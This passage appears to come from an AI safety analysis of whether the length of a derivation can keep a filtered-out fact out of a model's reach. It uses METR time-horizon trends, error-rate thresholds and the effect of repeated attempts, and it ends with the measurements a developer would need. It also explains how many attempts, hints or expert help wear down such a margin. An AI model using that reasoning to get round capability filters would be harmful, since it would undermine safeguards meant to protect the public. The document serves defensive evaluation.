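Any threshold applies to only one generation of models, and METR's 50 percent horizon for software tasks shows how quickly later generations can change it. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts GPT-4's horizon at about 4 minutes of human working time. METR put GPT-5's at 2 hours and 17 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in early 2026. Cotra forecast in January 2026 that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March thought this much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

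The latest figures are very uncertain because METR has few tasks that long. The 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not give reliable estimates above 16 hours.

The growth rate is better established. In its January 2026 revision, METR (2026) found a doubling time of 196 days since GPT-2 and 131 days since 2023.

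If the horizon doubles every D months, it will reach 16 times its current length in 4D months. At METR's two rates, a margin of 16 therefore lasts between 17 and 26 months. The 570-step threshold has a margin close to 16, since a model with an error rate of 2 percent has a 50 percent horizon of 34 steps. The next table shows how that threshold changes if the horizon for derivations grows as fast as the one for software.

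| Doublings of the horizon | Months at METR's two rates | One attempt is right | At least one of 1,000 attempts is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.001% | 1% |
| 1 | 4 to 6 | 0.3% | 96% |
| 2 | 9 to 13 | 5.6% | Almost certain |
| 3 | 13 to 19 | 24% | Almost certain |
| 4 | 17 to 26 | 49% | Almost certain |

The margin disappears gradually over about two years if the user has one attempt, but after a single doubling of the horizon if the user has 1,000 attempts and can recognise the right answer. Each doubling replaces the chance of success with its square root, which is much larger when the chance is very small. Recognising the right answer also gets easier, because a user with two candidates instead of 1,500 can run slow tests on them.

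These dates are not very sensitive to errors in METR's figures. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons with the uncertainty in the human times included, and the doubling time never changed by as much as 10 percent. If the human times were systematically off, the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that is only 1.2 doublings, which would shift the dates by five to eight months.

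A more serious objection is that the software tasks are too clean. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons at 80 percent success. The horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found for its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolation predicts. Even at the predicted rate, it would need five doublings, or about two to three years, to grow 33-fold.

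Part of this gap arises because some tasks are isolated, while others depend on a company's code, habits and earlier conversations. A derivation from textbook premises needs little of that background, so METR's tasks may be the closer comparison in this respect. But a derivation about the physical world has no automatic check, and in that way it looks more like the work inside OpenAI.

### Why hours of software work are not steps

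Nobody has measured how fast the horizon grows for scientific derivations counted in steps. Applying METR's rate to them is a guess, and converting its hours into steps is an even less reliable one. If a person needs five minutes for each line of a derivation, 12 hours is 144 lines, but at one minute per line it is 720.

Even for software tasks, difficulty doesn't rise evenly with the time a person needs. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks. Tasks that take a person half an hour were barely harder for the models than tasks that take two minutes, but beyond half an hour difficulty rose steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If ε had been constant per minute of human work, difficulty would have risen across the whole range.

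People and models also spend effort on different things. METR notes that agents often write in one go what a programmer writes in several rounds, and that they look things up less. In mathematics, an idea that takes a person a week may fit on a single line, as with the choice of candidate and counter in Moore's algorithm, while pages of routine algebra may take an afternoon.

METR also measures length differently, treating 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because different people could do them in parallel. But if a conclusion depends on all 1,000 answers, all of them count toward n, and one wrong answer invalidates the conclusion. A derivation could therefore be short by METR's definition but still be very long in terms of n.

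Horizons also differ between subjects. In a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) reports that horizons in mathematics are similar to those in software, while horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen was about two minutes. A derivation that stays within mathematics may follow the software trend fairly closely, but there is no reason to assume that a derivation that depends on judging which physical effects matter will do the same.

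### What a developer would have to measure

A developer who wanted to rely on a derivation's length to keep a fact out of reach would first have to find out what related results the filtered model retains. This requires testing the model on the fact and on intermediate results, each in several phrasings, then looking for the shortest derivation of the fact from any result it retains. Subject experts should do this search, because a missed shortcut would invalidate every later estimate.

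The developer would then need to measure ε on steps of the same size and kind. The risk is overestimating ε, which would set the threshold too low to protect the fact. Suppose a model makes 20 errors in 1,000 test steps, an apparent rate of 2 percent with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1.2 to 3.1 percent. The threshold is 570 steps at 2 percent but ranges from about 370 to 940 across the interval, so a careful developer would have to use 940.

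A developer can hardly test the threshold directly. To show with 95 percent confidence that a model succeeds less than once in 100,000 attempts, the developer would have to run about 300,000 attempts without a success. The alternative is to extrapolate from shorter chains, but curves that agree on short chains can differ by orders of magnitude on much longer ones. METR has the same problem with very high success rates. It estimates that measuring a 99 percent horizon would take about 300 very different tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1 percent of them faulty.

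Error rates alone would not be enough. The thresholds in the table depend heavily on the share of errors that a model can repair, so the tests should allow it to reason at length and use tools. They should also include repeated attempts, to find out whether failures recur at the same step, and runs with and without hints, to separate finding the route from following it. Evaluators also need to establish what a likely user could check, and how quickly. They can do all of this with harmless derivations of similar structure, but they need to measure how well the results carry over to another subject and repeat the whole exercise for each new model.

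### The case for and against relying on length

A long derivation protects a fact better than calculations that assume unlimited attempts suggest. Few users can run a model 1,000 times and test every answer. In an empirical subject, many steps have no proof checker, and a mistake in one of them may look entirely reasonable. Other people can fine-tune a released open-weight model or give it better tools, but its error rate won't halve on its own, so the margin that length provides against that model shrinks more slowly than the trend for new models implies.

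A temporary margin can still be useful. O'Brien and colleagues (2025) estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to twelve months. If a closed model is the first to complete some long derivation, its developer can monitor and refuse requests, and everyone else has that long to prepare before an open model can do the same. A filter that delays a capability by another two years is worth having if it has few drawbacks and nobody mistakes the delay for a permanent barrier.

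However, the developer has to be right about every quantity that enters the threshold. A retained formula, a hint in the prompt or a reliable check at the difficult steps can each be enough to make a chain of hundreds of steps manageable. The developer also can't rule out a shorter route, and may not learn that one exists until someone finds it. The margin offers the least protection against the people who matter most, those with enough expertise to supply a missing idea and recognise a right answer.

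The arguments against seem stronger than the arguments for the claim that a number of steps alone can put a fact out of reach. The arguments against are weaker when a long derivation also needs something that reasoning can't replace. If it needs a constant that nobody has published, even a model that makes no mistakes will end with a formula that has an unknown in it, and somebody will have to measure that constant.
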